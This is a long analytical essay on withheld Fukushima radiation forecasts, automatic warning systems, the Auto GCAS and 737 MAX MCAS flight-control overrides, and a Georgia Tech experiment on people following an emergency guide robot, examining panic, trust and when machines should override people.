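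The forecast for the morning of 12 March alone would have given no reason to avoid Tsushima. The main danger came on 15 March. The Investigation Committee concluded that people who left Namie or Minamisoma around three that afternoon had probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material. That evening a monitoring car in Namie measured 330 microsieverts an hour. At that rate, a person outdoors would receive Japan's average annual background dose in a little over seven hours.

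The parliamentary inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), surveyed 21,000 evacuated households by post and received 10,633 replies. About half of Namie's residents had temporarily gone to areas with high radiation. In their comments, residents of Namie, Minamisoma and Iitate complained about not being given the forecasts. One Minamisoma resident assumed the government had withheld them to prevent a panic.

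### How far fear of panic explains the delay

Goshi Hosono, the minister responsible for the nuclear crisis, said that the government had held back SPEEDI data and other information for fear of "creating a panic", according to *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts*, an excerpt from the same newspaper article. An internal science ministry memo of 19 March recorded a decision made on 15 March that the forecasts "could by no means be released to the public". The ministry disputes the memo's accuracy. But in The Japan Times' *ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012), Kan Suzuki, then the ministry's vice minister, said that releasing a worst-case estimate could have panicked people. He also denied that anyone had assumed a total release, but the Investigation Committee found that officials had briefed the ministry's leaders on a calculation that assumed one.

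According to a Japanese newspaper quoted in *What Did They Know...?*, Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, said on 23 March that he had hesitated to announce its estimate because it would cause "social turmoil". Outside the government, the head of the Meteorological Society of Japan asked members not to publish their own forecasts and later explained that "ordinary people may panic", WeatherWatch's *weather chief draws flak over plea not to release radiation forecasts* reports.

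Other evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The Investigation Committee wrote in its interim report that someone at the ministry's briefing on 15 March had warned of "unnecessary confusion" if the forecasts came out. Others at the meeting then denied this, and the committee deleted the passage from its final report. It kept its finding that in mid-April the agencies planned to publish the unit-release forecasts but withhold those based on other assumed releases, on the ground that these would confuse people. Confusion is a milder concern than panic, and explaining the forecasts would address it.

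Officials also had motives unrelated to panic. Toshiso Kosako, a radiation specialist who advised the cabinet, said the prime minister's office refused to release the results because it did not want to be responsible for costly evacuations if the estimates later proved doubtful. Hosono also called the data incomplete and inaccurate and said he had not seen them until 23 March. The science ministry accepted part of the blame in 2012 but argued that it had followed the government's disaster plan, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*.

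From 11 to 14 March, the agencies thought the forecasts were useless and did not consider publishing them. Fear of the public's reaction first appears in the record on 15 March, when reporters asked for the data and the ministry's leaders saw the worst case. That fear can therefore explain part of the delay after that date, and perhaps the failure to warn people that afternoon, but it does not explain why nobody had a plan for using or publishing the forecasts by then.

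Disorganisation also affected data that did not depend on SPEEDI. American aircraft measured the radiation around the plant from 17 to 20 March, so nobody could object that their maps rested on an assumed release. The regulator and the science ministry received the maps almost at once, but *Japan officials failed to use US data on spread of Fukushima radiation* reports that Edano apologised because the government had not used them. The ministry did not try to keep the maps secret. The Investigation Committee found that it asked the United States on 21 March to make them public, which happened around the next day.

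### Whether the forecasts were good enough

NAIIC concluded that, without release data, SPEEDI was not accurate or reliable enough for drawing evacuation zones. It also found that many people had misunderstood the estimate of 23 March. They thought the government had this map during the accident and ignored it, but the Nuclear Safety Commission had produced it afterwards from measurements.

The government's inquiry and an independent commission both thought officials should have used the forecasts. In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Masamichi Chino of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency tested the forecasts against readings from monitoring posts within 30 kilometres of the plant. The hourly forecasts got the general movement of the radioactive material right, usually with a lag of one to three hours. They did badly on the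 nearly calm mornings of 12 and 13 March, when small increases in radiation appeared in several directions at once.

Longer forecasts, which agencies requested for particular events, did better. At 6:51 on 15 March the regulator received one that correctly predicted contamination north-west of the plant by evening. Chino argues that this left enough time to take precautions there. The science ministry's own investigation reported that a SPEEDI forecast had enabled it to send a monitoring team straight to the north-western area. The forecast was evidently accurate enough to guide monitoring at a time when evacuees were driving into the contaminated area.

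The inquiries disagree less than they seem to. Officials need to know the dose to draw an evacuation zone, and SPEEDI could not provide it. But they needed only the relative pattern to tell people already on the move that the north-west would be the worst direction that afternoon. They could have published the forecast and stated that the size of the release was unknown and the timing might be wrong by a few hours.

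### What harm the withholding did

Some people received more radiation than they would have with a timely warning, but nobody can say exactly how much more. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), people from Namie and Iitate may have received the highest doses among the public, an estimated 10 to 50 millisieverts in the first year. Infants in Namie may have received 100 to 200 millisieverts to the thyroid. The World Health Organization expected any resulting increase in disease to be too small to detect. In late March officials checked the thyroids of children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate and found none above the screening level, but they did not visit Namie.

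Withholding the forecasts can explain only part of these doses. Iitate lay outside the early evacuation zones, and the government did not order its people to leave until 22 April, a month after the first SPEEDI estimate appeared. The public had the estimate during that month, so the failure then lay in the government's decisions. A bigger or faster evacuation would have had victims too. NAIIC counted 60 hospital and nursing-home patients who died in March from complications of the evacuation. A forecast might have been better used to keep frail people indoors for an afternoon.

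The clearest harm was to public trust. One Namie resident, who had unknowingly fled to the most contaminated area, told NAIIC that this would remain a source of fear for life. Sekiya (2026), in *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, writes that distrust began with the early communication and spread from nuclear engineers to scientists in general, including meteorologists. He blames SPEEDI and several other things, including Edano's repeated statement that there was "no immediate" effect on health, which many people later took to mean that there would be effects eventually.

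Secrecy did not keep people in their homes either. *Demographic transition and factors associated with remaining in place* found that the population of Minamisoma had fallen from 67,044 to 7,107 by 22 March. Most of the people who left had not been ordered to go. Some left because supplies were short, and others may have left because they doubted official information. It is hard to call this panic, given the shortages and the explosion of a nearby reactor building. A resident of Okuma told NAIIC that if the evacuation order had even mentioned the power station, "we could have reacted reasonably", by taking valuables and locking the house.

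### Warnings that go straight to the public

Earthquake alerts, by contrast, are sent automatically. Software detects the first tremors and warns phone users within seconds, which leaves officials no time to consider whether the public can cope. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (2025), published in *Science* by Richard Allen and colleagues, describes a system that uses phones as detectors. The system sent about 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries. Of the recipients who gave feedback, 85 per cent had felt shaking, and 36 per cent had received the alert before the shaking began.

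People's main mistake after such alerts is doing too little. Rémy Bossu and colleagues (2022) studied another phone-based system, the Earthquake Network app, and found that users understood and valued its warnings, mostly as a chance to prepare themselves mentally, but only a fraction dropped to the ground and took cover. Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues (2019) found much the same among residents who had received official earthquake warnings in Japan, where officials had feared that a radiation map would cause panic.

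These systems also make mistakes. Android's earthquake alert system badly underestimated the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey in February 2023, and few of the people in danger received its most urgent alert. A few seconds' warning with a simple instruction is also quite different from a radiation map that changes every hour and that people would need help to interpret.

A false alarm in Hawaii provides a harsher test, although a person caused it, not a machine. On the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that people should seek immediate shelter. The correction came 38 minutes later. Bhavini Murthy and colleagues (2019), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analysed what people wrote on Twitter. Before the correction, people expressed fear, passed the warning on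 and tried to find out whether it was true. Afterwards, many complained that they had not known what to do, and some said they no longer trusted the authorities. Tweets cannot show how many people took cover, and those running for shelter were probably not posting. But the people who did post were mostly looking for information, and they lacked advice on how to act.

A false alarm and a withheld forecast both reduce trust in the authorities. People can check, dispute or ignore an alarm, but the evacuees in Tsushima could do none of these things with a forecast they had never heard of. Where officials withheld the forecasts to control the public's reaction, they were manipulating people, and where they never thought of the evacuees as possible users, they overrode them without noticing. The woman in the fire-door example can at least see the door close, but a family driving north-west on 15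 March had no sign that anyone had made a decision for them.

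## Two aircraft systems that take control from pilots

Some machines overrule even trained professionals. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes the controls of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, and has saved more than a dozen pilots. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died when they crashed. Auto GCAS's developers studied a specific way pilots fail and measured how late a machine could step in. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS fault immediately, and its tests left out the alarms that would compete for their attention.

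### How Auto GCAS decides to take over

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. They may black out in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the terrain. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths to ground collisions. The *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same share of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26 per cent of aircraft losses, perhaps because that figure covers other aircraft too.

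Older systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* why warnings were not enough. False alarms made pilots trust the warnings less, some pilots misread a warning or made the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

Auto GCAS continually calculates what would happen if it took over now. The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions for other aircraft, notes that this means predicting the path of the escape manoeuvre, which differs from the aircraft's current path. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) divides the prediction into a short delay, a roll to wings level with a hard pull-up, and a climb. The calculation accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.

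The system then reads the height of the ground ahead from an onboard digital map. It divides the area into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each to form a single terrain profile. When the predicted escape path touches that profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it clears the terrain (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). It then returns control to the pilot.

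The developers had to decide how long the system should wait before taking control. They measured this in seconds because height alone is a poor measure of danger. An aircraft 300 metres up has ten seconds before impact if it is descending at 30 metres per second, but only two at 150 metres per second. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

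The developers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the interval in which Auto GCAS has to act. It begins when a pilot would no longer consider a takeover premature and ends at the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. Test crews approached that limit gradually, starting with at least four seconds to spare and working down through three and two seconds to no less than 1.5. They stopped earlier if they became uncomfortable.

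### Why preventing the crash comes last

The developers required the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. Collision prevention ranks last even though it is the system's whole purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains the first requirement with the example of a faulty orientation sensor. If the sensor gave the wrong orientation, the system could pull the aircraft into the ground, so it shuts itself off when it cannot verify the reading, leaving the pilot unprotected.

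The second requirement reflects how pilots react to interruptions. They can switch Auto GCAS off, and many would if it kept taking over during normal flying. Suppose the system prevents 98 per cent of ground collisions, which was the design target, and a more sensitive version would prevent 99.5 per cent. If pilots switched off the more sensitive version on one flight in ten, and those flights were as dangerous as the rest, it would prevent only about 90 per cent. It would prevent fewer collisions than the original if pilots switched it off on more than about 1.5 per cent of flights. An unnecessary takeover could also disorient a pilot who had been flying safely.

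A conscious pilot has several ways to stay in charge. Two arrowheads on the display in front of the windscreen move together as a takeover approaches, so the pilot can pull up first. Lockheed Martin also mentions a function for overriding the system, and a disoriented pilot who recognises the problem can have the autopilot recover the aircraft. A pilot who wrongly feels that the aircraft is level could use the override to cancel a needed recovery, but the developers accepted that risk and did not lock the pilot out.

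Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system earned their trust most by avoiding false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because its automatic pull-up matched the one they had learned in training. They were experts who had watched the system work many times, so their trust doesn't show how an ordinary squadron would react. According to a profile by the Service to America Medals, which honour US government employees, pilots at first resisted giving up control, but many changed their minds when the system saved its first life a few weeks after installation.

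### The pilots it saved

AGCAS had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to the official count in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Disorientation was the most common cause of these incidents. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s. The F-22 has one seat, so the total would be 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

Counting a save means judging what the pilot would have done without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with saving all three F-22s, but Lockheed Martin considers only one a definite save. Even a clear case has some ambiguity. In May 2016, a trainee over the American Southwest blacked out in a turn, without the tunnel vision that usually warned him. He came round to his instructor repeating "recover", saw the ground approaching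 fast and began to pull up. Auto GCAS had already rolled the aircraft upright. He might have had enough time left to save himself, but relying on that would have been risky.

The FAA VAIL Project reports a measure that doesn't depend on these judgements: in more than eight years with Auto GCAS, the F-16 had no accidents of the kind the system is meant to prevent. Such accidents are infrequent, and the page does not compare flying hours before and after, but the result would be hard to explain if the system had no effect.

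Underestimating how often pilots become disoriented can cost lives, as can overestimating it, and the evidence was once less settled. According to Air Combat Command, the system was working by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of data about disorientation and crashes into terrain. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme and found inconsistencies in the report behind that decision. The Air Force did not begin fitting the system across its F-16 fleet until 2013.

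The remaining worry is that pilots will overtrust the system. Its design assumes that they will fly as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to step in every time may fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could make this easier by showing exactly how close to the ground they can fly.

A newer US Navy system warns the pilot before it takes control. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes the version for older F/A-18s, which sounds and displays warnings, then levels the wings and pulls up if the pilot does not respond. The Navy used 16 of the 64 test flights to check for false warnings and unnecessary takeovers, and planned to introduce the system in early 2026. In budget documents quoted by Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), the Navy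 said Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the previous two decades.

### What MCAS did

Boeing designed MCAS to improve the 737 MAX's handling, not to rescue pilots in an emergency. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions their casings tended to push the nose up. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that Boeing added MCAS to counter this.

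The software relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. MCAS then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A single broken sensor could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly for as long as the fault lasted.

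Pilots could end this by using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. These steps were part of an existing "runaway stabiliser" procedure, which Boeing expected any trained crew to recognise and follow.

### The untested part of the assumption

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this class determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to assume this, and Boeing did so for all its models.

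Much of a system's apparent safety can depend on such an assumption. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flights. If one crew in a thousand fails to cope with it, the fault causes one crash in 100 million flights. If one crew in three fails, it causes one crash in 300,000 flights, with the same fault rate.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator but reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it was interested in how pilots responded to the movement, whatever the cause. It therefore did not simulate a broken sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and alerts that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds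 and had pilots evaluate it again, but the hazard class stayed the same.

The NTSB concluded that the assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. Its evidence came from three flights with a faulty reading, two of them on the same aircraft.

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several commands, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
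| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 commands in six minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two commands, the first only partly, then used the cutout switches | Crashed near Ejere, killing 157 |

No crew behaved as Boeing had assumed. Even on the flight that landed safely, the captain used the cutout switches only after several commands. He then turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. On the Ethiopian flight, the first command lasted nine seconds, and the captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser had begun to move.

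The Ethiopian accident is especially troubling because it came after a warning. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure requiring pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder showed two brief electric trim commands, which suggests someone had turned the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

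These details come from preliminary accident reports, and the NTSB said it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The procedure did work on the earlier Lion Air flight, but the crew needed several attempts, so that flight does not support a safety assessment that assumed an immediate response.

### Overrating people

Justifying an Auto GCAS override doesn't require a complicated theory of what the pilot wants, because hardly anyone wants to hit the ground. An unconscious pilot's silence contains no information, so waiting for an answer gains nothing. In the terms of the fire-door example, this pilot is well past the threshold for override. Override is harder to justify when the pilot is awake but fixated on a target, which is why the nuisance budget and the option to cancel matter. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also includes misjudged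 manoeuvres and flights into canyons with no way out among the accidents the system is meant to prevent. The system therefore covers more than incapacitated pilots, but it intervenes only at the point where hardly any ordinary plan could explain what the pilot is doing.

With MCAS, the pilots were right that the nose should come up, and the system wrongly pushed it down. Boeing overrated the pilots by relying on them to diagnose the error quickly while other alarms were sounding. This is the opposite of the panic theory, but a designer can hold both mistaken beliefs at once, distrusting people's motives while overestimating how much they can attend to.

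The crews' difficulty is not evidence of panic either. The Lion Air pilots kept countering the commands for six minutes. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so they respond late or to the wrong problem. This can happen to sensible, well-trained people, and telling them to stay calm would not help much.

The crew that survived did so by disconnecting the machine, so the crashes don't support giving machines more power over pilots. MCAS needed the rule at the top of Auto GCAS's list, which is to do nothing when its information might be wrong. Boeing's redesign came close to this rule. Air101 (2019) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator told Congress the new MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors differed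 by far more than 5.5 degrees on all three flights, so the new software would not have pushed the nose down on any of them.

### Changes to the rules

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked for new safety assessments of the 737 MAX and other airliners, with each assessment covering every alert a fault might set off. It also asked for validated ways to test manufacturers' assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

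In November 2020 the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again, with revised software, procedures and pilot training. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to existing designs. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

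The act also required new airliners after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. The last two versions of the 737 MAX were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required an additional check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Both changes address the confusion on the accident flights.

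In August 2024 the FAA revised its general rules on system safety, mainly to deal with hidden faults that cause a catastrophe only when something else fails. Those rules make machines less likely to fail, but manufacturers still have to find out how a crew will respond to a failure, and simulator tests can show this only if they include the alarms that would sound.

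## The 2016 fire experiment with an emergency guide robot

In an experiment at Georgia Tech, people faced with what looked like a fire followed a guide robot away from the marked exit, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had fought a machine that had gone wrong. Participants who had just watched the robot lose its way followed it as readily as those who had not. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) called this overtrust in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. The word fits some participants much better than others, because the robot failed in different ways and at different times.

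### The staged fire

The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*. Each received $10. The researchers didn't mention an emergency. They told the volunteers to expect to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a test on it. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*.

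The robot was a modified Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research machine, labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the team had already tested several designs on 368 people and found that arms made a robot's directions easy to understand. A hidden researcher steered the robot throughout, so the experiment measured how people respond to such a robot, not how well one could navigate on its own.

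The main study had two groups of 13. For one group, the robot went straight to the conference room. For the other, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before leading them to the right one. The researchers then closed the door, and the participants filled in a survey about robots and read their article. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off a smoke alarm.

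When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing with its white arms. It directed them to a back exit they had not used before. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through, which was in another direction. All 26 went where the robot directed them.

Paul Robinette, who ran the study for his doctorate, had thought that the team would need to do something to prove the robot trustworthy. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, explain why they expected the circling to put people off. In their theory, a person who relies on a robot takes a risk of

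R = Σ L · p

where L is the loss she would suffer from a particular failure and p is the probability of that failure. She follows the robot if R is no higher than she is willing to accept. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting should raise her estimate of p, and R with it. In the team's earlier virtual experiments, many people had indeed stopped following a robot that guided them badly.

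### How many people followed

The figure of 26 out of 26 excludes four people. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), which relays a New Scientist report, states that 30 people began the main study, but two never left the conference room and the researchers removed two others. These four are also not among the 42, which consists of the 26 in the main study and the 16 in later tests.

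The two who stayed in the room may never have seen the robot giving directions in the hallway after the alarm, so their staying is not evidence that anyone resisted it. They heard a smoke alarm and did nothing, as people often do in real buildings, and a robot in the hallway cannot help people who don't leave the room.

Thirteen people is also a small group for testing the effect of bad guidance. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, about one in 18 groups of this size would contain nobody who refused. The experiment could detect a large loss of trust but might well have missed a modest one. The general willingness to follow is less likely to have been a fluke, because about 95 per cent of the 112 participants in a later study, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), also followed.

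### Robots that had plainly failed

Since everyone had followed the robot, the team tested worse failures on another 16 people in three small exploratory groups.

For five people, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it was broken. After the alarm, the robot was in the hallway again, giving directions.

Another five had what Wagner's slides call an immobilised robot. This is probably the test Engadget describes, in which the robot appeared to break down during the fire itself and people still followed it. Because the robot could not move, following it meant going where it pointed.

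During the emergency, the robot gave the last six participants plainly bad directions. It pointed them towards a dark room with no visible exit, and furniture blocked the way in.

Robinette and colleagues report that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, three left by the marked exit and two waited with the robot. Everyone in the main study followed it, so all the exceptions were among the 16 people in the exploratory groups, of whom 11 followed, three left and two waited. The researchers add that most of the six people whom the robot sent to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in. No more than two of the three who left by the marked exit can therefore have been in that group, so at least one must have walked away from a robot that was broken or immobile.

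Wagner and colleagues give slightly different figures. They report that all 13 people who had seen no failure followed the robot, and that 27 of the 29 who had seen one "followed or stood by" it. That makes 40 people, one more than the 39 in the totals. The researchers may have classified one person differently in the two accounts, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

The exploratory groups show that a robot's failures can affect whether people follow it. If the failures had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 200 chance that all five people who did not follow were in these groups. Counting only the three who left, the chance would have been about 1 in 20. These calculations assume that the team assigned people to the groups at random, but it added these groups after the main study. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers wrote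 that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency.

### The reasons participants gave

Most participants said they had noticed the robot's mistake on the way to the room, so inattention then doesn't explain why they later followed it. Some said they followed it because of the words "Emergency Guide Robot". In answer to a question about trust, 81 per cent indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people worked out their answer afterwards from what they had done. If so, the survey adds little to the observation that they followed the robot.

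Several other participants dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Participants rated the fire low for realism. Many also said they had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot.

Nobody in the main study refused to follow the robot, so the researchers could not compare followers with people who refused. Participants who said they followed the robot because of its label might have followed it without one. The researchers therefore had several plausible explanations for why people followed the robot, but few ways to choose between them.

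### Authority, inattention or politeness

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure", which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Its label and flashing lights make this plausible. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner has since recommended that evacuation robots imitate the commanding presence of a human in charge, with features such as police-style lights and forceful gestures.

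But the authority may have belonged to the experimenters, who had asked people to follow this robot a few minutes earlier and had not told them to stop. The group with the broken robot partly tests this, because an experimenter had told them that the robot did not work. If people had been deferring only to the experimenters, this should have discouraged them from following it, yet most people in the exploratory groups still did. They could also have assumed that someone had repaired the robot, since it was lit up and giving directions again. A group that met a human guide, or the same robot without its label, would have helped to separate these possibilities.

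Wagner and colleagues suggest that many participants did not notice the marked exit and saw only one way out. By their own definition, a person trusts a robot only if she knows she could do something else. Someone who takes the only way out she sees has not weighed the robot's reliability.

This explanation is incomplete, because the participants had come in by the other doorway and knew it existed without needing a sign. People leaving a building usually prefer the door they came in by, as Sime found at Summerland, so it is surprising that none of the 26 chose it here. In the group whose robot had circled the wrong room twice, the bad guidance gave people a reason to doubt the robot, but it may also have left them less sure of their own way back. If these effects cancelled out, the two groups would behave alike even though people had noticed the mistake and thought less of the robot for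 it.

The most damaging objection to the experiment is that participants realized the emergency was staged. Ethics boards do not allow researchers to put people in real danger, and volunteers who know they are in a study may suspect that a fire is part of it. Anyone who suspects this would expect nothing worse than a short walk from following the robot. The researchers themselves suggested that people might have followed it out of politeness, or because they thought they had to do so to finish the experiment.

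Disbelief alone does not explain the result, because everyone in the virtual experiments knew there was no fire, and many still chose not to follow a robot that had guided them badly. Wagner and colleagues report that participants followed the physical robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. Politeness could account for the difference, since it is easier to ignore a robot on a screen than one in the same hallway. The experiment shows that people will follow a robot's directions when they have little reason to refuse, but not how many would do so if they thought their lives depended on it.

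*The Development of Overtrust*, a later study of trust in robots, offers the opposite explanation for the gap between the virtual and physical results. It suggests that people rely on a robot more when they feel they are in danger, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. This explanation fits poorly with the reports of participants who rated the fire unrealistic and said they did not feel threatened.

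The same study also wrongly states that the robot was supposed to lead people to the nearest exit in its first demonstration, when it was supposed to lead them to a conference room. The mistake makes the participants look more foolish than they were, because they would have had much more reason to doubt the robot's directions in a fire if it had already failed to find an exit than if it had failed to find a conference room.

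### Whether it was reasonable to follow

Many participants may have followed the robot because they thought it knew something they did not. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) warns that people may credit a robot with knowledge it does not have. Robinette and colleagues were concerned that people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it make mistakes in a related task.

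That belief may be reasonable. A building's emergency robot could be connected to the smoke detectors and so have information that a visitor lacks. Smoke had filled the hallway the participants had come in through, so it made sense to go the other way, as the robot indicated. The robot was also now using lights and pointers that it had not used on the way to the meeting.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the robot's earlier failure should matter. Suppose a woman starts out 90 per cent sure that a robot with this label knows which exits are safe. She thinks that a robot with this knowledge would still get lost on the way to a meeting room 20 per cent of the time, and that a robot without it would do so 60 per cent of the time. After watching it circle, she should put the probability that it knows the exits at

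(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.75

She should then follow it unless a needless walk to the back exit would be more than three times as bad as ignoring a correct warning. The back exit was real, so even a needless walk would have got her out.

A breakdown is stronger evidence that the robot doesn't know the exits. If she thinks that 5 per cent of robots that know the exits would break down on the way, and 60 per cent of those that don't, the probability that this one knows them falls to about 0.43. Following it is then sensible only if a needless walk would be less than about three quarters as bad as ignoring a correct warning. That is quite possible when the walk is short, but she would have much less reason to be confident.

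Wagner and colleagues' formula compares following the robot with a safe alternative, so it predicted that people would refuse to follow. But the marked exit did not look safe to someone who saw smoke and a robot pointing the other way. When both routes carry some risk, a person can think poorly of the robot and still follow it.

None of this excuses going into the dark room. The participants there could see that the way was blocked, could see no exit, and knew another way out. The robot might conceivably have been leading them to a door hidden in the dark, but they would have had to trust it a great deal to act on that possibility, and its behavior had given them little reason to trust it at all.

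Following the robot counts as overtrust only if the person had reason to doubt it, and the groups differ greatly by that standard.

| What the robot did | People | What they could tell | Was following it overtrust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided them well, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | Nothing was wrong with it | No |
| Got lost, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | It had failed at a related task | Doubtful |
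| Broke down on the way, then gave directions | 5 | An experimenter had said it was broken | Probably, unless they thought someone had repaired it |
| Was immobilised | 5 | It could not move, but could still point | Probably, though it might still have had information |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | The direction looked wrong | Yes |

The best-known finding, that all 26 people followed the robot, is therefore weak evidence of overtrust, because half of them had seen nothing wrong and the other half had reasonable grounds to follow it. The strongest evidence comes from the group of six, which is far too small to show how common overtrust is. The two people who waited with the robot are hard to classify because they neither followed its directions nor left. Waiting could have been as dangerous as following its directions in a real fire.

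Wagner (2024) still concludes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots, relying on them when they should not. That is fair if "should not" is based on what the researchers knew, since they controlled the robot and had made it unreliable. But the participants could judge the robot only by what they had seen.

### What the result says about panic

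Some of the same researchers had previously assumed that people in emergencies panic. In *Incorporating a Model of Human Panic Behavior for Robotic-Based Emergency Evacuation*, Robinette and Howard argued that evacuation robots must understand how people react in an emergency, and proposed giving them a model of panic. In the 2016 experiment, participants opened a door, found smoke, and went in an orderly way where the robot pointed. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), from Wagner's group, cites the fire researcher Kuligowski for the finding that panic is rare and that people tend to leave calmly in crowds.

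This result counts against the argument for deceiving or forcing people. The robot's lit sign and arms were enough to send every participant in the main study past a familiar exit to one they had never seen. A designer who wanted people to use the back stairs would not have needed to tell them falsely that the front stairs were on fire.

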